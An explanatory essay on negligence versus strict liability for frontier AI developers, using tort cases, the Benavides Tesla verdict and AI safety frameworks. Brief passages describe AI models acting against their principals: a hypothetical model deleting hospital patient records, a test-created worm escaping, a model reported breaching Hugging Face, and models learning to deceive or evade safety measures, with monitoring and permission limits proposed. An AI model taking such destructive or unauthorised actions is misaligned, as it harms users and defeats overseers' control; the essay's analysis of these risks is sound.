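# Reasonable Care or Liability for Results: Standards of Legal Responsibility for Frontier AI Developers

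## What separates a duty to take care from a duty to answer for the result?

Developer liability is the legal responsibility of a company that builds an AI model for harm that the model causes. Under a best-efforts standard, a court judges the company's conduct and makes it pay only if it was careless. The main standard of this kind is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Under an outcome-based standard, the company can be made to pay because its model caused the harm, however careful the company was. The main form of this standard in tort law, the law of civil wrongs, is strict liability.

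The choice matters most for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Harm can arise when they train a model, test it for dangerous capabilities, use it internally (often to write their own software) or release it to customers or the public. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm during testing, and the worm escapes and damages millions of machines.

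A more ordinary accident shows how the rules differ. Suppose a hospital connects a released model to its computer systems to organize its files, and the model deletes the patient records. Before release, the developer had run every test known at the time, and none had revealed this kind of behavior. Whether the developer must pay depends on which rule the court applies.

### Negligence

The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) defines a tort as an act or omission that causes legally cognizable harm (harm that courts will remedy) to persons or property. American tort law is mostly state law. Judges made most of it case by case, though legislatures have changed parts by statute. Its purposes are to compensate injured people, to deter dangerous conduct and sometimes to punish. The duty to take care does not depend on a contract. As van der Merwe and colleagues explain,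 a company owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, so a patient who has never heard of the developer may have a claim, as may the hospital that bought the service.

Tort liability comes after harm, when an injured person sues. Under regulation, a legislature or agency sets safety requirements in advance, and officials can penalize a company for ignoring them even if nobody gets hurt. These requirements also matter in tort suits, because judges usually treat a breach as strong evidence of negligence, and compliance as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability.

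A negligence claimant must prove duty, breach, causation and damage, each as more likely true than not. Duty is the legal obligation to take reasonable care toward particular people or against particular kinds of harm, and breach is the failure to take that care. Causation requires that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the connection between them is direct enough, which usually excludes harm that the defendant could not reasonably have anticipated. Damage is an injury that the law recognizes.

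The hospital would have trouble showing the kind of damage that negligence law covers. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts have been less willing to hear negligence claims for purely economic losses such as lost revenue, and the developer's lawyers would say that the cost of rebuilding a database is such a loss. A patient who received the wrong drug because her chart was gone would have a stronger claim. Even if the court accepted the hospital's loss, the hospital would still have to prove breach, and it would probably fail. If a prudent developer would have done no more than this one did, there was no breach and the hospital bears its own loss. But reasonable care requires more than testing. A developer that ignores a bad test result, or lets a model erase files without asking anyone to confirm, may be in breach even if it ran a full set of tests. The example therefore assumes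 that the developer also acted sensibly on what it found.

Reasonable care is the care a reasonably prudent person or firm would take in the circumstances. It does not depend on how hard the defendant tried. The classic authority is the English case *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837). Menlove had built a haystack near the edge of his land, close to two cottages Vaughan owned. Hay can heat up and catch fire by itself, and for five weeks people warned Menlove about the stack. He had insured his stock and answered that "he would chance it". He did cut a chimney through the hay, but the stack caught fire anyway, and the fire destroyed the cottages.

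The trial judge told the jury to judge Menlove by the caution a prudent man would have used, and the jury found for Vaughan. Menlove's counsel sought a new trial, arguing that the jury should have considered whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment, since a man should not be liable for the misfortune of lacking a first-rate mind. They added that "ordinary prudence" was too uncertain to serve as a rule. Chief Justice Tindal thought their own test was the uncertain one, because liability based on each person's judgment would be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual", whereas juries had always been able to apply the prudent-man rule. He also thought that Menlove was as much the cause of the fire as if he had put a candle to the stack, even though the hay had ignited spontaneously.

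So a frontier developer is still liable if it missed a precaution that a prudent developer would have taken, however sincerely and hard its staff worked on safety. A developer that took all such precautions is not in breach merely because its managers cared little about safety. Courts decide which precautions a prudent developer would take partly by looking at industry custom and partly by weighing the burden of a precaution against the harm it might prevent.

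### Strict liability

Under strict liability, the claimant must still prove causation and damage, but not breach. The defendant cannot avoid liability by proving that it took excellent care. The hospital would therefore win if the court accepted that the law recognizes its kind of loss.

Strict liability also makes causation easier to prove. In negligence, the hospital would have to identify a missing precaution and show that it would have prevented the deletion, which is hard when even the model's makers do not fully understand its behavior. In strict liability, the hospital only has to trace the loss to the model. This is simple enough when its own logs record the deletion, but it can be very hard in other cases. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that when a criminal uses an AI system to help steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

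American courts use negligence as the default standard and confine strict liability to particular fields. They apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and in a qualified form to defective products.

### Best efforts in contract

The phrase "best efforts" comes from contract law, where the default is closer to strict liability. *Is This Really the Best We Can Do?* (Thau, 2021) cites *Stees v. Leonard*, an 1874 Minnesota case in which a builder had agreed to put up a building on a lot that turned out to be quicksand. The court held the builder in breach anyway and remarked that he could have taken on a more limited obligation. Parties who want to promise less write an efforts clause into the contract, under which one of them agrees to use "best efforts" or "reasonable efforts" to bring something about. They typically do this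 when success depends on outsiders or on events that neither side controls.

Most American courts see no difference between "best efforts" and "reasonable efforts", though many business lawyers believe that "best efforts" obliges a company to do nearly everything in its power, and they spend time negotiating it down to "reasonable efforts". In *Bloor v. Falstaff Brewing Corp.* (1979), a brewer that had promised its best efforts to keep up the sales of an ale lost the case after sales dropped, but the judge wrote that it did not have to bankrupt itself and could give reasonable weight to its own interests. English and Canadian courts do treat some efforts terms as more demanding than others, according to Adams in *Interpreting and Drafting Efforts Provisions*.

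A minority of American courts equate best efforts with good faith, which is closer to the test that Menlove wanted. Thau objects that this makes the clause meaningless, because every contract already contains a duty of good faith. Although a promise of best efforts sounds demanding, most courts read it to require roughly what negligence law requires of everyone, and they measure conduct against an outside benchmark in both cases.

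### Obligations of means and of result

The most exact statement of the contrast comes from civil law, the family of legal systems built on codes, such as those of France and Belgium. French lawyers distinguish an obligation of means (*obligation de moyens*) from an obligation of result (*obligation de résultat*). Arroyo Matteucci (2012), in *Breve comentario sobre obligaciones determinadas o de resultado*, credits the French jurist René Demogue with formulating the pair in a treatise of 1925, though she finds the underlying idea already in Roman law. Martinez Simon likewise credits Demogue with putting older thinking in order. The distinction reconciled two articles of the old French Civil Code. One required a debtor only to show the care of a good head of household (*bon père de famille*), while the other made the debtor pay for any failure to perform that did not come from an outside cause.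 French courts came to apply the stricter article where the contract promised a result, and to require proof of carelessness where it promised only effort. Deschamps and other writers on medical liability also discuss this distinction for physicians.

*Content and Performance* (Fontaine, 1992) uses the two standard examples, a doctor and a carrier. The doctor promises attention and skill but not a cure, so a patient who stays ill must prove that the doctor was not diligent. The carrier promises that the goods will arrive intact, at the agreed place and time. If they arrive broken, the court presumes fault, and the carrier avoids liability only by proving something like force majeure (an overwhelming event outside its control), not by showing that it drove carefully.

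Contracts do not always make clear which kind of promise they contain. A set of international contract principles that Fontaine helped to draft lists some clues: the wording, the price, the risk normally involved in reaching the result, and the other party's ability to influence performance. In the hospital's case, the last two favor the developer, because nobody can yet guarantee how a new model will behave and the hospital decides which files the model can reach. If the contract created an obligation of means, the hospital would have to prove that the developer lacked diligence and would probably lose. If the developer had promised that the records would survive, the hospital would win, since a failure inside the developer's own model is hardly an outside cause.

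The label given to a duty can greatly affect what a court orders. In 2021 the European Commission sued AstraZeneca for 300 million doses of Covid-19 vaccine under a contract that promised "Best Reasonable Efforts". A Brussels judge read the phrase as an obligation of means and ordered 50 million doses by set dates, with penalties for missing them (Schanze 2021, *Best Efforts in the Taxonomy of Obligation*). Schanze doubts that negotiated contracts divide cleanly into obligations of means and obligations of result, and Fontaine also treats the two as reference models with many variations between them.

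### The standards in between

Tort law has its own intermediate forms, two of which, gross negligence and recklessness, are easier on defendants than ordinary negligence. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 425. “Gross Negligence” Explained* (2025), a model jury instruction, defines gross negligence as taking no care at all, or falling very far short of how a reasonably careful person would behave. Recklessness also involves the defendant's state of mind. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3113. “Recklessness” Explained* (2025), written for elder-abuse cases, a defendant is reckless if they knew that harm was highly probable and knowingly disregarded the risk. These distinctions matter because some statutes grant immunity for anything short of gross negligence, and because in California a signed waiver may release a defendant from ordinary negligence but not from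 gross negligence.

Other rules are harder on defendants. A legislature or court can keep the negligence standard but reverse the burden of proof, so that the developer must show that it took reasonable care. This is still milder than an obligation of result, because a developer that proves it took care avoids liability. Products liability requires the claimant to prove a defect instead of a breach. The Congressional Research Service presents it as a form of strict liability, but van der Merwe and colleagues more accurately call it a mix, since some of its rules resemble negligence and the balance varies from state to state.

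| Standard | What the claimant must prove, besides causation and damage | What defense remains | Who wins the hospital case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recklessness | The developer knew that harm was highly probable and disregarded the risk | It did not know, or it acted on what it knew | Developer |
| Gross negligence | The developer took no care, or departed extremely from reasonable care | Any shortfall was not extreme | Developer |
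| Ordinary negligence | The developer owed a duty and fell short of reasonable care | A prudent developer would have done no more | Developer, probably |
| Negligence with the burden reversed | Only the facts that trigger the presumption of breach | The developer proves that it took reasonable care | Developer, if it can document its precautions |
| Products liability | The developer sold a product that was defective at the time of sale | The model is not a product, or it had no defect | Uncertain: it depends on the state's test for a defect |
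| Full strict liability | Only that the activity falls under the strict rule | The model did not cause the loss, or the law does not recognize the loss | Hospital |

Against a developer this careful, the hospital has a real chance only in the last two rows. If the developer had skipped a test that its competitors ran routinely, and that test would have exposed the problem, the hospital would probably win in ordinary negligence, though one omission may not amount to gross negligence. A developer that released the model with no testing or safeguards at all would be grossly negligent. If a developer's own tests had shown the model wiping files in most trials, and it had released the model unchanged to hospitals, a jury could find it reckless.

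Reversing the burden of proof matters most when evidence is missing. Suppose the developer says it ran the tests but kept no records of them. In ordinary negligence, the hospital may lose because it has no access to the company's internal workings and so cannot prove what the developer failed to do. If the burden is reversed, the developer loses because it has no records to prove that it ran the tests.

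## How do courts decide what reasonable care is when a technology is new?

Jurors can judge a careless driver from their own experience of driving, but few have ever tested an AI model, and a young industry may have no settled practice to compare the defendant with. Courts then consider the cost of the precaution the defendant left out, the customs of the trade, the dangers someone in the defendant's position could have foreseen, and the requirements of statutes. They developed these criteria for older technologies, and most of the leading cases concern ships, medicine and machinery.

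### Weighing the precaution against the risk

The best-known test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about an accident in New York Harbor in January 1944. While adjusting the lines that held a group of barges to a pier, a tug's crew let the barges break loose. One of them, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in the barge's bottom, and the barge sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant, or bargee, had gone ashore the previous evening. If he had been on board, he could have raised the alarm, and nearby tugs could have pumped the barge out. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was at fault for leaving it unattended.

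Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L, for loss) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is in breach if

B < P × L

Hand put no figures into the formula. He reasoned that wartime traffic was heavy and crews were constantly moving barges, so it was fair to expect a bargee on board during daylight working hours. The owner therefore had to bear part of the loss.

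Suppose a developer could spend $2 million on an extra round of testing before it releases a model, and without the testing there is a 1 in 100 chance of an accident costing $1 billion. The expected loss, P × L, is $10 million, which is five times the cost of the testing, so a developer that skips the testing is in breach. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, P × L is $1 million and skipping the testing is reasonable. Strictly, the comparison should count only the harm that the testing would prevent, so if the chance is 1 in 100 and the tests catch half of the dangerous faults, they are worth $5 million.

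Hand's formula depends on P, the probability of harm, and for a new technology nobody knows P. A harbor insurer could count how many barges broke loose each winter, but a developer about to release a model unlike any earlier one has no such record, and two competent engineers could easily disagree about P by a factor of ten. Hand later conceded in *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949) that the burden of care was the only one of the three variables that could ever be quantified, and often not even that. Judges rarely read the formula to juries and usually tell them only to decide what a reasonably careful person would have done. Lawyers use it mostly to organize an argument. A claimant who can point to a cheap precaution and a grave danger has a strong case even if no one can state the probability.

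### Custom in the trade

Hand had decided a case of that kind fifteen years earlier. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when an easterly gale caught them off New Jersey, and two of the barges sank. The weather station at Arlington had broadcast a forecast of increasing winds. One tug master on the same route heard the gist of it and sheltered behind the Delaware Breakwater, and three other tows followed him in. The masters of the *Montrose* and the *Hooper* heard nothing because the radio sets on board did not work. The sets belonged to the masters, and the tugs' owner had neither supplied nor checked them.

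The owner's best argument was that tug companies did not generally supply radios. Hand (1932) accepted that only one line did so, but rejected the defense. An adequate set cost little, was reasonably reliable if maintained, and gave the barges great protection. Common practice is usually reasonable practice, he wrote, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up new devices, and courts must ultimately decide what care requires. He held the tugs unseaworthy and their owner liable.

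*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites *The T.J. Hooper* for the rule that custom cannot override reasonable practice. Many tugs already carried radios at the time, although lawyers often describe the decision as condemning an entire industry. A tug captain testified at trial that about 90 percent of coastwise tugs had them, many belonging to the masters, and the trial judge found their use almost universal. On appeal, Judge Learned Hand counted only the sets that owners supplied. Even so, he stressed that there was no settled custom against radios. Some owners had thought them necessary, and a court could at least say that those owners were right and the others too slack. The decision is therefore strong authority for condemning a company that lags behind its more careful competitors, but weaker authority for requiring a precaution that nobody has yet adopted.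 Hand did say, however, that some precautions are so imperative that even universal neglect is no excuse.

Courts still treat a failure to follow industry safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence, according to van der Merwe and colleagues. Kierans and colleagues conclude that AI standards such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework can therefore carry legal weight, even though they are voluntary.

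Medicine has long been the main exception to Hand's rule. Traditionally, American courts judge a doctor in a malpractice case by the customary practice of the profession, and a doctor who followed it wins. The patient must usually prove what that practice is through expert witnesses. Judges doubted that jurors could evaluate clinical decisions, and they trusted doctors more than tug owners to put safety ahead of cost. A number of states now ask what a reasonable doctor would have done, though custom still matters a great deal there.

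In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court held two ophthalmologists negligent as a matter of law even though they had followed their profession's usual practice. Barbara Helling had complained to them for years about eye irritation, which they attributed to her contact lenses. When one of them finally measured her eye pressure in 1968, she was 32 and glaucoma had already destroyed most of her field of vision. Experts on both sides agreed that the profession did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about 1 in 25,000 people of that age had the disease. The doctors won at trial and on the first appeal, but the Supreme Court, citing *The T.J. Hooper*, ruled that they should have tested her because the test was cheap and harmless and the damage from glaucoma is permanent.

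Here, unusually, the probability of harm (P) was known, so the Hand formula is easy to apply. At an assumed price of $4 a test, doctors would spend $100,000 to find one case, which many people would think a fair price for saving someone's sight. But that sum leaves out false alarms and the examinations that follow them, which the profession may have considered when it settled on its custom.

Justice Utter agreed with the result but was uneasy about calling the doctors careless, because they had done everything their profession prescribed. He would have preferred to impose strict liability openly. He was right to be uneasy, because a court that finds a breach where practically every competent practitioner would have done the same comes close to holding the defendant liable for the result, even if it calls the ruling negligence. The state legislature passed a statute the next year to restore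 the professional standard, but the court later read it narrowly. Few courts elsewhere have followed *Helling*.

### Foreseeability and hindsight

No one can take precautions against a danger that no one could have anticipated, but courts do not limit foreseeable dangers to those the defendant actually knew about. *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a products liability suit over missing warnings, concerned an insulation worker who had handled asbestos for more than thirty years and fell fatally ill. The federal appeals court held the manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field, which meant they had to keep up with the research and test their own products. A danger can therefore be foreseeable even if a company chose not to look for it.

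The outcome also depends on how precisely the defendant must have been able to foresee the accident. Och (2026) writes in *Negligence & AI* that the central question is often whether a reasonable company should have anticipated the general category of risk and taken proportionate steps against it. Claimants can already point to well-known categories such as hallucination (when a model invents false information), misuse and overreliance. On this approach, the developer in the hospital case could not avoid liability merely because no one had seen a model delete patient records before. The court would consider whether destructive mistakes by models with access to files were a known danger.

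Deliberate misuse by a third person is a harder case. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts now tend to treat such misuse as an "intervening cause", which relieves the defendant of liability, only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. Warnings from AI experts and the companies' own acknowledgments make it easier to argue that misuse of AI models is foreseeable. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability for entirely foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought such liability socially undesirable, and state courts could disagree about AI in the same way.

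A danger that is obvious at trial may have been unknown at the time of the accident. In *Roe v. Minister of Health* (1954), two patients at an English hospital had been paralyzed after receiving spinal anesthetics in 1947. The hospital had stored the glass ampoules of anesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, which seeped in through cracks too fine to see. The profession learned of this danger only in 1951, from a textbook. The Court of Appeal found no negligence, and Lord Justice Denning wrote, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles." He added that a hospital that continued the practice after the warning could not complain if a court found it negligent.

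Jurors may struggle to follow this advice because they know what happened later, and slow litigation makes it harder. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the business federation filed with several trade groups in support of the carmaker Tesla, gives the example of the three-point seat belt. It was invented in 1959, and by 1968 seat belts were compulsory in new cars across the United States. A jury in 1970 might easily have thought a car from 1960 defective without one. To prevent this kind of mistake, a Florida statute requires courts to assess a product's design by the state of the art when the product was made, not when it injured someone.

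### Statutes and regulations

If a statute already requires a precaution, the court has less to decide. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a man driving a buggy at night without lights died in a collision with a car. New York law required lights, and the state's highest court held that leaving them off without an excuse was negligence in itself, not just evidence for the jury to weigh. In other states, violating a statute is evidence of negligence or creates a presumption of negligence that the defendant can rebut.

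The statute must also have been meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. In the English case *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), waves washed sheep off a ship that lacked the pens required by law. The sheep's owner sued and lost because the pens were meant to prevent the spread of disease, not to keep sheep from being washed overboard. By the same reasoning, a developer that failed to publish a safety report on time would not automatically be negligent toward a hospital that lost its records.

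Complying with safety regulations is weaker evidence of reasonable care than violating them is of negligence. Regulations usually set a minimum, and the manufacturer often knows more about its product than the regulator does. When *The T.J. Hooper* came to court, a federal statute covered radio transmitters, which let ships call for help, but not receivers. Hand thought the statute had no bearing on the case. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician lost her forearm after a clinic injected an antinausea drug that reached an artery. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the drug's label, which mentioned the danger. The US Supreme Court held that the approval did not bar her suit, since the manufacturer could have strengthened the warning on its own initiative.

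Legislatures can make compliance a fuller defense. Congress had expressly barred states from adding to the federal requirements for medical devices, so in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Supreme Court rejected a suit over a catheter that had passed the FDA's full approval process. Statutory safe harbors for AI developers would likewise limit how far a court could go beyond the approved standard.

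### Boilers, aircraft and software

Steam boilers were subject to two different liability rules at the same time. After a series of steamboat disasters, Congress provided in 1838 that a burst steamboat boiler was prima facie evidence of negligence, so the owner had to prove that he had been careful. On land, claimants had a harder task. In 1864 a boiler at a paper mill in Schuylerville, New York, exploded and flew through the buildings of a neighbor, Losee. He argued that the mill's owners should pay for the damage however careful they had been, and relied on *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), an English decision that imposed strict liability for water escaping from a reservoir.

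In *Losee v. Buchanan* (1873), a New York court refused to impose liability without negligence for damage caused by a mill boiler. "We must have factories, machinery, dams, canals and railroads," wrote Commissioner Earl, who thought that people living nearby were compensated by the general good. New York therefore applied the negligence standard to mill boilers while they were still a serious danger. What care required in practice changed later, as insurers inspected boilers and, in the early twentieth century, engineers and state governments wrote construction codes.

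The law at first held aircraft operators strictly liable for damage on the ground. In *Guille v. Swan* (1822), a balloonist came down in a New York garden, and the court made him pay for the vegetables he flattened and for those the crowd trampled as it rushed in after him. A model law of 1922, which some twenty states adopted, made aircraft owners absolutely liable for such damage. In 1938, the American Law Institute's first *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of the law for judges, classed flying as an ultrahazardous activity.

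Most of those states later repealed or changed their statutes. In *Crosby v. Cox Aircraft* (1987), a plane had run out of fuel and crashed onto a garage in Seattle. The Washington Supreme Court required proof of negligence, as most states by then did, partly because flying had become common and careful operators could keep its risks low. It did so even though the second *Restatement* had kept strict liability for ground damage. In Britain, a 1920 statute made aircraft owners liable for ground damage without proof of negligence, and the current act, from 1982, keeps that rule.

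Software developers have faced very little liability, whether for negligence or under strict liability. The newsletter Hyperdimensional describes a "liability wall": companies disclaim responsibility in contracts that users have to accept, most tort liability concerns physical harm, and lawyers have struggled to say what standard of care a programmer owes. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that the few courts to consider whether software is a product have mostly declined to treat it as one unless it is part of a physical object.

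*Hyperdimensional* also sees signs that courts' resistance to software liability is weakening, such as the litigation over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and was involved in several car crashes. The appeals courts allowed those claims to proceed but did not find that the company had been negligent, so the example supports only a modest conclusion. Decades of commercial software have produced few precedents on careful programming, leaving courts now hearing suits over chatbots with little to draw on.

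### Driver assistance and the *Benavides* verdict

Software in a car is part of a physical product, so people injured in crashes have found it easier to sue. Tesla's Autopilot can steer and control the car's speed, but the driver must stay attentive and ready to take over. Tesla won two California trials over Autopilot crashes in 2023 (Claims Journal, *Tesla Settles Another Fatal Crash Lawsuit Ahead of Jury Trial*, 2025). One was the first trial of a lawsuit alleging that Autopilot caused a death (Nayak, *Tesla convinces jury its Autopilot wasn’t at fault in first lawsuit*, 2023).

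*Benavides v. Tesla* arose from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. He had pressed the accelerator and was traveling at 62 miles per hour. The car ran through a T-intersection and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. According to the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car had detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian but did not sound an alert or brake. Tesla's manual restricted the steering feature to highways and limited-access roads, but drivers could turn it on elsewhere. In three months of ownership, McGee had triggered 23 "strikeouts" for inattention, and he often restored the system by pulling over and shifting into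 park and back into drive.

The claims that reached the jury, for defective design and failure to warn, fell under products liability rather than negligence, but the arguments resembled those in *The T.J. Hooper*. Tesla argued that its design matched the state of the art in 2019 and the engineering guidance of the time, which left drivers to decide when to use such features. The claimants replied that General Motors already used geofencing, which blocks a feature outside approved areas, to keep its Super Cruise system on suitable roads, and that federal accident investigators had recommended such limits to Tesla and other manufacturers in 2017. Judge Beth Bloom held that a jury could find Autopilot's design defective. As with the tug radios, the precaution was not a general custom, but the claimants could show that a competitor had found it workable.

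In August 2025 the jury assigned 33 percent of the responsibility to Tesla and 67 percent to McGee, who had already settled. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that the victims were bystanders, whereas most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers, who in most states would collect nothing if they were two-thirds to blame. The jury also heard suggestions that Tesla had deleted crash data, and evidence that it had exaggerated what Autopilot could do. This may have affected the size of the award as much as the design did.

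Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla's appeal is pending in the federal Eleventh Circuit. The Chamber of Commerce argues in its brief that the features Tesla left out were not industry custom in 2019, and that no car at the time would have prevented the crash. It also objects that Tesla might have limited its liability by offering no driver assistance at all. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has asked the court to overturn the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems died in committee in March 2026.

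Electrek reports that Tesla has settled one case after another, including a suit over a fatal pedestrian crash in June 2026. Tesla also settled a case in which a court had ruled that public statements about Autopilot by its chief executive, Elon Musk, could support a legal claim. Settlements compensate the families, but they give courts no chance to say what a careful manufacturer should have done. A jury verdict does not bind other courts, so the Eleventh Circuit's opinion may matter more to other manufacturers than the award.

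### Is there a pattern?

Liability rules have not all moved in the same direction as technologies became familiar. American aircraft law was strict at first and relaxed as flying became common, and legal doctrine offers a reason, since judges deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous consider how common it is. But New York chose negligence for mill boilers when explosions were still frequent, and Britain has kept strict liability for aircraft through a century of growing familiarity. Software has moved, if anything, from almost no liability toward more. With so few technologies to compare, and with legislatures responsible for several of the changes, these are better read as separate histories than as evidence of a general pattern.

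The evidence is firmer that, whatever rule courts apply, they expect more care as knowledge spreads and precautions become cheaper. A tug owner did not need a radio receiver before weather broadcasts existed. Storing ampoules in phenol was not negligent in 1947 but would have been a few years later. After General Motors showed that geofencing worked, Tesla had to explain why its cars lacked it.

The change could be quicker for AI developers. A carmaker's design choices are largely complete when the car leaves the factory, but many AI developers run their models on their own servers and can add safeguards after release. A claimant could argue that such a developer should have added a safeguard as soon as a competitor showed that it worked.

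## What would reasonable care require of a frontier AI developer?

A frontier developer can be careless in training a model, testing it, using it internally, protecting it from theft, releasing it or monitoring its use. At each stage, a claimant would name a precaution the developer failed to take, and would want a document showing that a prudent company would have taken it.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others have published safety frameworks, and California's SB 53 now requires large developers to do so. These frameworks list the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and the safeguards it intends to add when a model reaches them. Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a general risk management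 framework and a 2024 draft guide on the misuse of foundation models, the broadly trained models behind most current AI products.

The newest document is an accord that executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House on September 29, 2026. It recommends internal controls on what models can do, a dedicated team to run the controls, an outside auditor to check them and an independent board committee to oversee the work (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball).

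A company that signed the accord would struggle to argue later in court that outside audits were impractical, or that nobody expected models to break into other people's computers. The accord is much weaker evidence of what a developer should have done before September 2026.

A company's own framework has a similar status. American courts usually let a jury hear that a company broke its own safety rules, but they do not treat those rules as the legal standard. Otherwise a company that promised more than the law requires would be worse off than a competitor that promised nothing.

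NIST's framework has the opposite weakness, because it is hard to say what would count as violating it. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, Choi (2024) points out that the framework lists broad principles such as safety, fairness and explainability but leaves the thresholds to "human judgment", and that NIST acknowledged a lack of consensus on how to measure these principles. Kierans and colleagues think the framework can carry legal weight, but they want NIST to add detailed templates and require companies to record why they accepted a given risk.

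### Precautions at each stage

Kierans and colleagues write that a model could become able during training to deceive people or get around safety measures, so auditing should begin then. A claimant would ask whether the developer tested the model at intervals or only at the end. Signatories of the EU Code agree to run lighter evaluations at set points in development. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Marius Hobbhahn, founder of the testing group Apollo Research, told a Senate hearing that evaluations should be mandatory during both development and internal use.

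Once a model is trained, the obvious precaution is to test whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and to give the testers enough time. The White House accord covers such tests, and the EU Code generally requires developers to bring in outside evaluators as well. A developer's internal messages can matter as much as any code of practice. Citing the *New York Times*, Duball reports that OpenAI staff raised concerns about cybersecurity months before one of the company's models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Executives had called for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. If a jury accepted that account, OpenAI would be in much the same position as Menlove after the warnings about his haystack.

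Internal use is harder for outsiders to judge because companies publish little about it. Kierans and colleagues warn that a developer may give a model wider permissions inside the company than any customer would, without regulators knowing. A claimant would point to limits on those permissions, human approval for destructive actions, and logs as precautions the developer should have taken. Hobbhahn also recommended that companies preserve their agents' "chain of thought", the written reasoning a model produces as it works, so that investigators can trace what it did. Signatories of the accord promised to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026), with no exception for models that the public has never used.

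A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Developers can guard against theft with precautions familiar from other kinds of computer security: limiting access, encrypting the weights, and setting alarms for large data transfers. Signatories of the EU Code agree to protect their models against outside hackers and disloyal insiders, and NIST's draft guide also covers theft. Kierans and colleagues answer the developer's likely defense, that the thief caused the harm, with the example of nuclear operators, who remain liable for what third parties do if the operators failed to secure the plant.

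The care required before release depends partly on whether the developer can withdraw the model. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can start with a few trusted users and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. A company that publishes the weights cannot recall them, so a claimant would expect it to have first tested how easily outsiders could remove the safeguards by retraining. NIST's draft advises developers to have misuse under control before they deploy. Choi thinks a developer has a stronger argument that harm was unforeseeable if third parties retrained the model and it then behaved very differently. That argument seems weak where the retraining only removed safeguards, since developers know that people do this to open models.

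After release, reasonable care would include watching for misuse, fixing faults and telling people who may be affected. Kierans and colleagues find a model for this in cybersecurity, where developers have a duty to patch their software. The EU Code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, but the time runs from when the developer learns its model was involved. According to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies in October 2026 to report incidents and repair the harm, and warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". Ignoring this warning would not in itself be negligence, because it is not a regulation, but a claimant could cite it.

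### A prudent company, a profession or an algorithm?

These documents help only if the court knows whom to compare the developer with. Under the ordinary standard, the court compares it with a reasonably prudent AI developer. Choi explains that this standard takes some account of role, so a court might expect a model's designer to have the knowledge of someone with a doctorate in machine learning but expect less of a person who cleans training data. Ignorance of a commonly used technique would be no excuse, but the law would not expect a developer to apply research that is not yet well established in practice.

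Choi cautions that reasonable care works well when people broadly agree on good practice, but programmers still disagree, after decades of argument, about how to write safe software. He therefore thinks the professional standard, which judges doctors and lawyers by the custom of their field, is arguably a better fit for AI. That standard allows professionals to follow a minority school of thought, so different approaches to safety could develop side by side. Experts would still have to testify about what the industry does, and courts could still condemn obviously unacceptable practices.

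The law professor Chinmayi Sharma goes further in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*. She would require AI engineers to hold a license before building commercial products, and would have them develop technical standards and police one another, as doctors do.

Her proposal would supply the profession that Choi's standard needs. Licensing boards support the courts' trust in doctors because they can end the career of a doctor who puts profit ahead of patients. AI engineers have no such boards, and their employers decide when a model is ready. Until a profession exists, a court that deferred to custom would be deferring to a few companies, whose position is closer to the tug owners' than to the doctors'.

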